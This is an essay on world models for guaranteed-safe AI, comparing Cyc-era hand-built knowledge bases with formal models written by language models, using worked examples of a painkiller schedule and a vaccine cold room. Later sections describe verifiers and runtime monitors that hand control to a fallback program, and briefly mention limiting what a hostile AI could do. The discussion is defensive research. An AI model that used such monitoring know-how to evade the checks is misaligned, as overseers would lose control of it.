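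Simple logic has drawbacks, as the foot arteries illustrate, and some projects keep a large body of statements in order without it. The mathematical library Mizar uses much richer logic and has a computer check its proofs. But Mizar's proved theorems don't need revising when new experimental results come out. In biology, someone has to do an experiment to find out whether a protein removes a tag from a histone, and a curator then has to read the paper.

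## 2020 to 2026: language models as authors of formal models

Language models learned from text, without the hand-entered common sense that Lenat had thought necessary. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Predicting "alive" after "Napoleon's death saddened Wellington, who was still" is easier for a model that has learned that dead people don't feel sad. Through this training, language models picked up much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's builders typed in, although nobody can read it off as a list of axioms. They also learned to write formal languages, so they can now draft the kinds of formal models that people used to write by hand.

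### Pronouns as a test of common sense

The pronoun puzzles that Lenat liked to cite, such as the one about the councilmen and the demonstrators, show how quickly this happened. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such puzzles as a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each puzzle has two possible answers, so guessing will be right half the time.

No system did better than guessing on the original Winograd schema puzzles until 2018, when one got 57.1 percent right, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later, the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1 percent, about as well as people do. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that several systems passed 90 percent by 2019, after their developers trained them further on puzzles of this kind.

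The extra training makes the scores less impressive, and a system can exploit weaknesses in the puzzles without understanding them as a person would. But the results show that a program can pass this test without hand-written axioms about councilmen or violence.

### Lenat and Marcus's proposal

Language models can answer questions about almost anything, but Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that the text they produce is plausible but not necessarily correct. They listed 16 desiderata for a trustworthy AI system and held that Cyc's approach could in theory meet many of them. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each piece of knowledge, so a person can audit even a long argument. Lenat and Marcus concluded that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine language models with Cyc's approach.

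Their proposal seems to have had little effect on how people use Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adopts their list and adds two items, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and describes its reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm. The more general idea of having a language model write formal statements and a separate program reason with them is now common in research, but that program is usually a planner or theorem prover that anyone can download.

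### A painkiller every four hours

Someone who wants a formal model describes a situation in English and asks a language model to write it in a formal language. For planning, the usual choice is PDDL, in which each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterward. A probabilistic program can also include probabilities, such as a one-in-fifty chance that a nurse forgets a dose. A language model can also write an ontology. In each case, another program tries to read and run the result, and the language model uses any error messages to repair it.

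Suppose a hospital wants a model of the rule that patients must wait at least four hours between doses of a painkiller and may have at most four doses in 24 hours. The language model's first draft keeps track of two numbers, the hours since the last dose (h) and the doses given today (d). It contains one action:

| Action | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Give a dose | h ≥ 4 and d < 4 | h becomes 0 and d goes up by 1 |

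If the draft has a missing bracket, it will not parse, and the error message will point to the line. Once the language model has fixed this, a simulator starts with h = 4 and d = 0, gives one dose and gets stuck. Now h is 0 and no action can raise it. The simulator reports a dead end, and the language model adds the action it forgot:

| Action | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wait an hour | always | h goes up by 1, and at midnight d becomes 0 |

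The simulator can now run for a year without an error, but the model is wrong. The hospital's rule limits doses in any 24-hour period, while d counts doses in a calendar day. Because d resets to 0 at midnight, a nurse in the model can give six doses in 20 hours, at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00, 20:00, midnight and 4:00. A verifier could still prove that no patient gets more than four doses in a calendar day.

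A theorem prover cannot find this mistake by checking for contradictions, because the model contains none. Someone could find it by comparing the model with the hospital's rule. A simulation could also reveal it, but only if somebody thought to count the doses over a 24-hour period that crosses midnight.

### Parsing, running and being right

Researchers who test machine-written models have to decide which of these faults to count. *Text2World* (2025) had language models write PDDL for hundreds of subjects and found that even the best showed limited ability. *Agent2World* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scoring stages. A PDDL model must first parse and pass a standard validator. If it does, the benchmark compares its conditions and effects with those of a reference model. The painkiller model would pass the first stage and lose points in the second.

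Some newer benchmarks do not use a reference model in this way. *PDDLCoder* (2026) tests whether plans made with the generated model work in a simulated environment, and does not claim that the generated model means the same as the original. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a planner checks the models, and fixed templates turn each formal problem into the English description that the language model receives. These descriptions leave out much less than ordinary writing does, so the language model has to supply few of the unstated assumptions that occupied Lenat's team.

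Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, measured separately whether generated formal models run and whether they are right. They asked five language models to write a formal model of each of nine simple games from a description, three times per game, and compared the results with reference models they had written themselves. In this comparison, a score of 1 means that a generated model has everything in the reference model and nothing else.

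| Language model | Game models that ran | Identical to the reference | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 of 27 | 9 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 of 27 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 of 27 | 6 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 27 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 27 | 1 | 0.17 |

Of the 135 game models, 134 ran, but only 28 matched the reference. The comparison ignores differences in names, but a model can still lose points for harmless choices, such as splitting one state into two, so the number of acceptable models is probably higher than 28. The experimenters also turned off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the scores, and stronger language models have come out since.

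Some of the differences were plainly errors. One game's description allows two levels of bid and explicitly excludes any others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four levels and 101 states. A planner that uses this model may recommend a bid that the game doesn't allow.

For open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce supplies, only 104 of 135 formal models ran. Four of the five language models now had the opposite fault and mostly left out things the experimenters expected. In a third set of tests, about situations that depend on local customs, 98 of 140 formal models parsed as written, and 125 passed the checks after the experimenters cleaned up stray formatting.

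The third set also tested whether naming a country changed the formal models. For one story about power in a workplace, Llama wrote a model with 8 states when the setting was India and one with 16 when it was the United States. Each language model had only one try per version, so some differences may be due to chance. An automated checklist of what each formal model should include gave almost the same scores with and without the country's name, so the scores alone would not have revealed the changes.

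Language models have similar trouble with ontologies. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) tested whether they could identify the 2,771 axioms of nine existing ontologies. For axioms of the form "every A is a B", performance was 0.642 on FOAF, an ontology about people and their connections, but only 0.218 on one about music. FOAF is well known on the web, so the models may have seen it in training. The study concludes that language models can suggest useful axioms to an ontology's builders but cannot replace them. In *CQ4OE* (2026), nine language models had to build ontologies from the questions each ontology should be able to answer. They were more reliable at finding the right terms than at arranging them in a hierarchy or writing axioms about them. OpenCyc had the same weakness, with plenty of terms but few rules.

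The results for specifications, which state what a program should do, are mixed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) used machine-written specifications to predict whether 557 pieces of code met their requirements. Even without the specifications that failed to parse, the predictions were slightly worse than guessing. But in *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write specifications for programming problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Training raised the share of test problems for which the model produced an acceptable specification within four tries from 14 to 84 percent, so low scores on these benchmarks may not last long.

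### Millions of lines of proof

Language models have made the most progress with proofs, because a checker can reject every invalid proof and the model can keep trying. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Cyc's staff took almost four decades to accumulate 30 million assertions. A line of proof is not equivalent to an assertion about the world, but the comparison shows how much less labor formal writing now takes.

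In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after confirming four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
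- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it.

To do this, people had to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, not 17 million lines, and computers did the rest.

Sometimes the statement itself takes a lot of reading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of machine-written code, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The author also looked at the 290 recent OpenAI papers that came with Lean code. In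 about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

The post also gives an example of a statement that looks right but isn't. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement. Someone who tries to prove it will discover the mistake, because no proof exists.

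### What a proof checker cannot confirm

That protection is missing when the mistake is in an axiom, because nobody has to prove an axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports a Lean proof of the hypothesis that depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. A world model may need thousands, since few facts about hospitals or people follow from mathematics.

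Suppose the hospital corrects its painkiller model so that it counts doses over any 24 hours, and adds the axiom that four doses in 24 hours are safe for every adult. Lean will then accept a proof that the nurses' schedule is safe. But the axiom is false for some patients with liver damage. Another patient may be taking a cold remedy that contains the same painkiller, and the model does not count those doses. A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the model's definitions and axioms, so it cannot detect facts about patients that the model omits or gets wrong.

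Proofs about software are a case in between. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries cover inputs under 64 megabytes and assume a formal model of RISC-V chips and the Linux operating system. If a real chip behaves differently from the model, the proof does not apply to it. But engineers design chips to follow an exact written description, which someone building a model can copy, while nobody has a comparable description of a patient.

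Software is also easy to test. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into 613,318 lines of Lean. Before proving anything about a function, they ran the translation and the original on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A second agent then reviewed the work. The translation covers 16 percent of CPython so far. Writing the proofs led to 418 bug reports about the original, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the program or corrupt its memory. Comparing results this way is a very good check on a machine-written model, but a hospital can't try an untested schedule on tens of thousands of patients to see whether the model predicted the results.

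### Who checks the axioms

The builders of a hand-built model have thought about each statement at least once, when they wrote it. In a machine-written model, an auditor may be the first person to think about a statement. At three minutes each, one person could read 80,000 statements, as many as SUMO has, in 4,000 hours, or about two years of work. The harder problem is that people often misread formal statements.

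Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people, most of them not specialists in formal logic. The participants read rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether the robots might lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules. They were right 45 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

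Worse, participants tended to approve the rules. When the rules allowed the robots to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also found 25 earlier papers that claimed people can interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

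Specialists make mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about a logic that engineers use to specify how systems behave over time, and some of its participants had training in that logic. If users misunderstand what they have written, the software will check the wrong property without warning. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a collection of mathematics problems that researchers used to test AI systems, and found errors in about 40 percent of the formal statements.

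Wang and colleagues report that two experts reviewed 100 specifications written by a language model and found 10 that were wrong, although all 100 had passed automatic tests and review by other language models. In all 10, the model had correctly described what the program should produce but had left out a condition on the program's inputs, such as a limit on the size of a number. Cyc's builders made the same kind of mistake when they left out a condition that seemed too obvious to mention.

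Wang and colleagues also give a rough idea of how many errors reviewers miss. Of 14 specification errors they found in another set of 300 problems, a reviewer had caught 12, and the other two emerged only when someone tried to prove that two versions of the specification agreed. In nine of the 14 cases, that proof had already succeeded despite the error because both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

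For a rough estimate, suppose that 10 percent of a machine-written model's axioms are wrong and that reviewers miss one error in seven. After they correct the errors they find, about 1.4 percent of the axioms are still wrong. If a safety proof uses 30 axioms and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are true is about 65 percent. The real figure could be much better or worse, since 14 errors are a small sample and programming problems differ from hospitals.

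Other language models can help with the reviewing, but their judgments are not independent. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority may vote for a wrong specification. It proposes having a language model write each specification in two languages with very different structures, so that it is less likely to make the same error in both. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) finds that language models are useful for flagging specifications for human review, but not reliable enough to make the final decision.

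Most of these reviewers checked whether a formal statement matched a written problem. A hospital's auditors must also decide whether the written rule is true. Someone trained in logic can notice that the painkiller model counts calendar days, but the hospital probably needs a pharmacist to notice that it leaves out the cold remedy.

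## 2022 to 2026: the case for human-authored models in guaranteed-safe AI

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI do not expect people to type in a model of everything. They want people to understand and approve the model that a safety proof depends on, even if a machine drafts much of it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

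| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI system's design. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly machine-written, that human experts have fully audited |
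| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

The highest level has no world model because some proofs don't need one. Whether a sorting program puts every list in order, for example, doesn't depend on what the world is like.

Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings they know well or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach gives people the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where it applies, and they place it at level 4 or 5. That seems too high. An engineer who fits an aircraft model to wind-tunnel data has not derived it from the laws of physics, so the description of level 3 is a better match.

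They also concede that models built entirely by hand may not be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. A machine would then have to learn or generate the model. If a language model writes it as a program, the result could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

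### A model that scientists could understand

David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, had described a more ambitious plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, posted under the name davidad. The plan depends on what he called the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that developers could train a world model accurate enough to get humanity through the period of greatest danger from AI, and that a group of people could understand all of it as well as scientists understand existing science.

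AI services would write most of the model, and people would review it much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system would record who had checked each part, where reviewers disagreed and where they relied on someone else's judgment. Dalrymple expected the machine to learn more than people could follow. Developers would discard whatever people could not understand, so only the rest would influence what the system does.

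He thought this was feasible for world models but not for plans of action. Go, for example, has simple rules, but the best possible play goes far beyond anything people understand. His 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems* therefore proposed that people check the ontology and the specification and rely on a formal proof for the plan.

It is less certain that people can check even those. Dalrymple acknowledged in a 2022 post that people are poor judges of formal statements only a few hundred lines long, and Siu and colleagues' experiment with capture-the-flag rules soon supported this. One of his reasons for hope was Google's codebase. It has several billion lines, and by his account at least three people have reviewed each one. But programmers can run their code and see it fail, whereas a false axiom about the world may never produce an error message. Dalrymple has since marked the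 post as largely outdated, although his later work still relies on people to approve what machines write.

### How shared terms avoid ontology identification

A small example illustrates the argument for human authorship. Suppose a clinic keeps vaccines in a cold room that must stay at or below 8 °C. An AI system controls the cooler and proposes to switch it off for an hour each evening, when electricity is expensive.

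1. People write or approve a model of the room in terms that they chose, such as temperature, door and cooler.
2. They write the specification in the same terms: the temperature never exceeds 8 °C.
3. The AI system proposes a plan, which is a list of times to switch the cooler off and on.
4. The verifier uses the model to work out what the plan could do to the temperature.
5. The plan goes into effect only if the verifier proves that it meets the specification.

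Nobody needs to know how the AI system represents temperature. The proof would be just as good if the system had learned some strange mixture of temperature, time of day and electricity price. The designers of Arbital's diamond-making machine, by contrast, had to find the representation of carbon inside programs they had not written.

The argument works here because the plan consists of switching times, and the model covers their effects. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" is harmful, but they would then have to find its beliefs inside a neural network, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

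The problem also comes back if part of the specification is learned, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow for concepts that are hard to define. For example, a neural network might classify vaccines as spoiled or usable. People would then have chosen the word "spoiled" but not its meaning, which would be whatever the network had learned.

People who define every term themselves still have to connect those terms to the physical world. In his 2023 list, Dalrymple wrote that specifying the absence of a catastrophe is still hard, mostly because it requires linking high-level human concepts to physical causes. He hoped that AI systems of about human ability could do much of this work, one level of description at a time, starting from subjects such as quantum chemistry.

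### Bounds instead of predictions

A safety model can leave out a great deal if it is a sound over-approximation. This is the main answer to those who remember Cyc and may object that nobody ever finishes writing such a model. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees does not predict the temperature, but it can still be correct, and a safety proof may need nothing more.

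Suppose the thermometer in the cold room reads 4 °C and may be wrong by up to half a degree, so the air is at 4.5 °C or less. With the cooler off, the air warms by at most 0.02 degrees a minute when the door is shut and at most 0.2 degrees a minute when it is open. The model allows staff to open and close the door at any time and doesn't include their reasons for doing so.

The worst case for a pause of m minutes is that the door stays open throughout:

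T ≤ 4.5 + 0.2m

This bound is 16.5 °C for the proposed hour, so the verifier rejects the plan. It would accept a 15-minute pause, because the air then stays at or below 7.5 °C whatever the staff do.

Now suppose the clinic installs a door closer that limits the door to ten minutes open in any hour. The bound for the hour-long pause becomes:

T ≤ 4.5 + (10 × 0.2) + (50 × 0.02) = 7.5

The verifier accepts the plan. It doesn't matter whether someone opens the door once for ten minutes or ten times for a minute each.

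Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviors for each person and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behavior that is both readable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

Bounds can also apply to probabilities. Suppose the door closer's exact failure rate is unknown, but it fails on at most one evening in a hundred. The verifier can assume the highest rate and prove that the chance of exceeding 8 °C on any evening is at most 1 percent.

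However, the verifier rejects many plans that would have been safe. If nobody opens the door during the hour, the air reaches at most 5.7 °C, even without a door closer. A bound can also be wrong: if a delivery driver wedges the door open with a crate, something happens that the model rules out. The clinic's engineers could safely leave out the reasons people open the door, but they needed to include the ways it could stay open.

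Dalrymple had a second reason for leaving people's behavior open. In his 2023 list, he wanted to penalize plans that make the world diverge from what would have happened without AI. An AI system with an exact forecast of what people would have done could then score well by making them follow it. If the model leaves their behavior open, he argued, the system can best limit the divergence by not interfering with them.

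A commenter objected that AI could drive people insane with propaganda, and that it would be very hard to write a specification that rules this out. Dalrymple replied that the AI system would submit only a plan and a proof, with no argument about what people should value. He thought propaganda would mainly be a risk if someone misused the system by giving it a detailed model of how people respond to language. The commenter then asked how anyone would define "divergence". This is a fair question, because almost everything a powerful AI system does will affect people somehow.

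### Dickson on Mars landers and viruses

Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but the proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure, and reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

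Dickson considers living things far harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate whole bodies for years, starting from measurements that nobody can make.

Ammann replies that a bound requires much less. The proof about the cold room starts from "at most 4.5 °C", not from the position of every molecule. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no combination lets the virus in. This test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

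Checking pairs of proteins is a much smaller task than simulating a body, though Ammann concedes that the full biosecurity plan is beyond current abilities. The check also covers only one way of doing harm. Dickson had pointed out that someone could use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, and such a sequence would not need a protein to enter the cell.

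Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more modest goal, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal requires a list of sequences and a proof about a machine, but no model of the human body. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, has suggested a stricter version that makes only sequences on an approved list. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would show only that the machine keeps to their list.

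In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro argued that engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also thought that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everything in ordinary life. A skeptic answered that someone who knew only those laws and had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes. In practice, engineers would measure how fast a cold room warms up. A bound on the warming rate based on those measurements is reliable only for the conditions they tested, and it may fail on the hottest day of the year.

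Another commenter pointed out that designing a system carefully does not protect everything else it touches. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. A sound model would have to allow that server to do anything in response to any request, so the verifier could not approve a plan that uses it.

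Dickson also pointed out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes, since it may have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but then somebody has to make sure that the hardware is sound.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before it surpassed human experts. The evidence so far partly supports this distinction. Language models can now prove properties of software on a large scale, but the formal models they write often contain mistakes.

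### Hatfield-Dodds on useless guarantees

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He does not oppose formal verification, but he would rather spend the time listing possible threats and asking directly why each would or would not be a problem. He also pointed out that even small AI models have far too many parameters for verification tools. That limit matters less for guaranteed-safe AI, since the verifier can check a system's plans without analyzing its parameters.

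Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can write over-approximations that are both sound and useful. A model in which the cold room can reach any temperature is sound, but no plan would pass. If the engineers narrow the possibilities until some plans pass, they may leave out the crate in the door. He would like to see a working demonstration before he believes that someone can write such a model for a complicated system.

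Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in a simulation that uses three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the paddle, and the simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on how wrong the springs can be. The robot is evidence that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can be both useful and sound.

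Ammann's better reply is that engineers can watch for the model's mistakes. A monitor compares the real system with the model while it runs and hands control to a more cautious program if the two differ. Ammann also describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the cautious program could still recover if it took over.

In the cold room, the cautious program could be an ordinary thermostat. Suppose it can stop any further warming as soon as it takes over, and the AI system decides every five minutes whether to leave the cooler off. With the door open, the air warms by at most one degree in five minutes. At 5.8 °C, the air cannot pass 8 °C within two steps, so the AI system stays in control. At 6.3 °C, the air could reach 8.3 °C, so the thermostat takes over at the next step, when the air is at most 7.3 °C. The verifier only has to check ten minutes ahead. This is a good answer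 to Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only for short periods, and it works even if there is a crate in the door.

Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee is relative to the model, and the monitor checks the model. However, a monitor helps only when there is time to recover. If a laboratory releases a virus because its model was wrong, discovering the mistake afterward will not undo the release.

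Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to people who think the world is too complex to model. First, they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but an explicit assumption can still be false. Second, they argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be right, but people might not be able to read those models.

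### Worden on the social world

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) discusses proposals by Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but his argument also applies to guaranteed-safe AI. He agrees that people must be able to prove things about a world model, so he rejects neural networks as a way to build one. He objects that descriptions of world models concentrate on physics, although AI systems can also do harm by influencing what people think and do.

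Worden explains why this is harder to model. Theories in physics usually have clear limits. Newton's laws, for example, work at speeds far below the speed of light, and within that range a few assumptions account for a huge amount of data. Theories about societies have fuzzy limits, and most aren't meant to predict what people will do. A modeler can allow for this with broad probabilities, but the AI system may then have to refuse more actions.

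Worden gives the example of people who talk to a chatbot and assume that it has feelings. He thinks a world model should include what users believe about the chatbot, but he admits that it is unclear how to use this information, except in extreme cases such as a user in a dangerous state of mind.

Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model allow every possible human reaction. This works in the cold room because the clinic can keep the vaccines cold whatever the staff do, but it fails when the harm is something people do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a heart medicine. A model that allows every reaction includes the possibility that the person stops after any answer, even a good one, so the verifier cannot approve any answer. To distinguish good answers from bad ones, the verifier needs a model of how people respond to advice, which Worden considers an unsolved research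 problem.

Ammann accepts much of this. Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. It fits better where the science is solid, as in the control of electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann also expects it to make critical software much harder to attack, which would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do.

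### The position in late 2026

By late 2026, the most practical work on this approach dealt with systems that people had designed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple led before Ammann became its director. ARIA canceled a planned £18 million project to develop the machine-learning side because Dalrymple and colleagues at the agency expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. It put more effort into tools for writing and checking models instead. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and success there would provide little evidence about models of bodies or societies.

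## What four decades of hand-built models predict for guaranteed-safe AI

Steve Omohundro's proposed DNA gatekeeper would let a synthesis machine print only sequences on an approved list. This requires one of the simplest world models proposed for guaranteed-safe AI, while a general rule that an AI system's advice must not harm people would require one of the most complicated. The record of Cyc, SUMO and the medical ontologies suggests that the gatekeeper is feasible but that guaranteeing the advice rule is not.

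Few writers on AI safety have compared their proposals with these projects. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits expert systems with an advantage over language models, because their conclusions followed from the stored facts and rules if those were correct and the program reasoned soundly. It treats the labor of writing knowledge down as formal rules as the main obstacle. Labor does not seem to have been the whole problem, since Cyc came last in Project Halo with a knowledge base about a hundred times as large as its rivals'. If it had been, language models would have solved most of it. Nobody seems to have checked a specific safety proposal against the failures of the older projects, so the comparison has to rest on inference.

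### A list and a rule

An order for DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the molecule's four building blocks. In Omohundro's proposal, a biosafety board decides which sequences are safe. The gatekeeper compares each order with the board's list and passes on only exact matches. If s is a sequence, the rule is:

prints(s) → approved(s)

The rule about advice is almost as short. If a is a piece of advice and q is any person, it is:

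gives(a) → ¬∃q harms(a, q)

The difference is in what people have to write down before a verifier can use the rule.

| | DNA gatekeeper | Advice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Terms to define | order, sequence, approved list, print command, printed molecule | advice, person, belief, choice, cause, harm, and whatever can harm people, such as drugs, debts and icy roads |
| Assumptions | The machine prints only what the gatekeeper sends, and prints it correctly. | How people will understand the advice, what they will do, and what will happen then |
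| What the verifier checks | Whether the machine can print anything that is not on the list | Whether any consequence for anyone counts as harm |

A programmer can prove that the gatekeeper compares orders with the approved list correctly without knowing any biology, because the board judges whether the DNA is safe. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a far more ambitious idea, a machine that proves its DNA is safe for humans, and says that about 40 percent of the RNA in people is still unknown.

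Worden gives an older example of such a simplification. A steam locomotive is a complicated machine, but it runs on rails, so engineers who assess its safety don't have to consider streets, fields and beaches.

### Unexpected orders and unexpected people

The program that diagnosed a car with measles had no rule for rejecting cases its builders had not foreseen, whereas the gatekeeper rejects all of them. A researcher who has changed one letter of an approved sequence will be refused, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Most current safeguards reject only known dangers, so they can miss new ones. DNA suppliers, for example, typically screen orders against databases of known dangerous pathogens, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

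Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to cut their heating bill, and it suggests turning off the radiator in the spare room. This is good advice for most people, but not if a baby sleeps there, or if it is January and the water pipes run along an outside wall. A burst pipe may also harm the neighbor downstairs, who has never used the chatbot. Builders could add each exception to the model, as they did for patients who lie to their doctors, but they would keep finding more.

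The gatekeeper's model is incomplete too. The board might approve two individually harmless fragments that a customer could join into something dangerous. The proof does not cover this, because the model has no term for what happens to DNA after it leaves the machine. A list of 10,000 fragments has 100 million ordered pairs, so the board could not review them one by one. It would need a program to screen them, or a policy of approving only fragments that are hard to join.

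The gatekeeper is also easier to maintain. If a new study shows that an approved sequence is dangerous, the board deletes one line. The axioms about the machine change only when someone replaces or modifies it. A model of harmful advice would need corrections whenever a drug, a law or a common fraud changed. Even the Gene Ontology, which covers only what genes do, needs constant upkeep.

Grounding can fail even for the gatekeeper. Suppose the machine keeps its four building blocks in separate bottles, and a technician swaps the bottles for A and T. The approved sequence GAT then comes out as GTA. The proof about the gatekeeper's software is still valid, because it covers the commands, not what is in the bottles. The laboratory can catch the mistake by having a separate instrument read a sample of the printed DNA, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring harm.

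### Seven person-years or seven hundred

Lenat's estimate of 80 minutes per rule gives a rough idea of the labor. The table below assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. It also gives the probability that every axiom is faithful, assuming that each is faithful with probability 0.999 and that errors are independent. An axiom is faithful if it is true of the real things its authors had in mind.

| Axioms | Labor at 80 minutes each | Probability that all are faithful |
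|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 7 weeks | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | about 6.7 person-years | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | about 670 person-years | practically 0 |

Two hundred axioms might be enough for the gatekeeper and its machine. Ten thousand would be very few for a system that gives advice, since Cyc had a million in 1995 and still needed far more. At the $100,000 per person-year that Cyc's published totals imply, 10,000 axioms would cost about $670,000 and a million $67 million, either of which a large AI company could afford.

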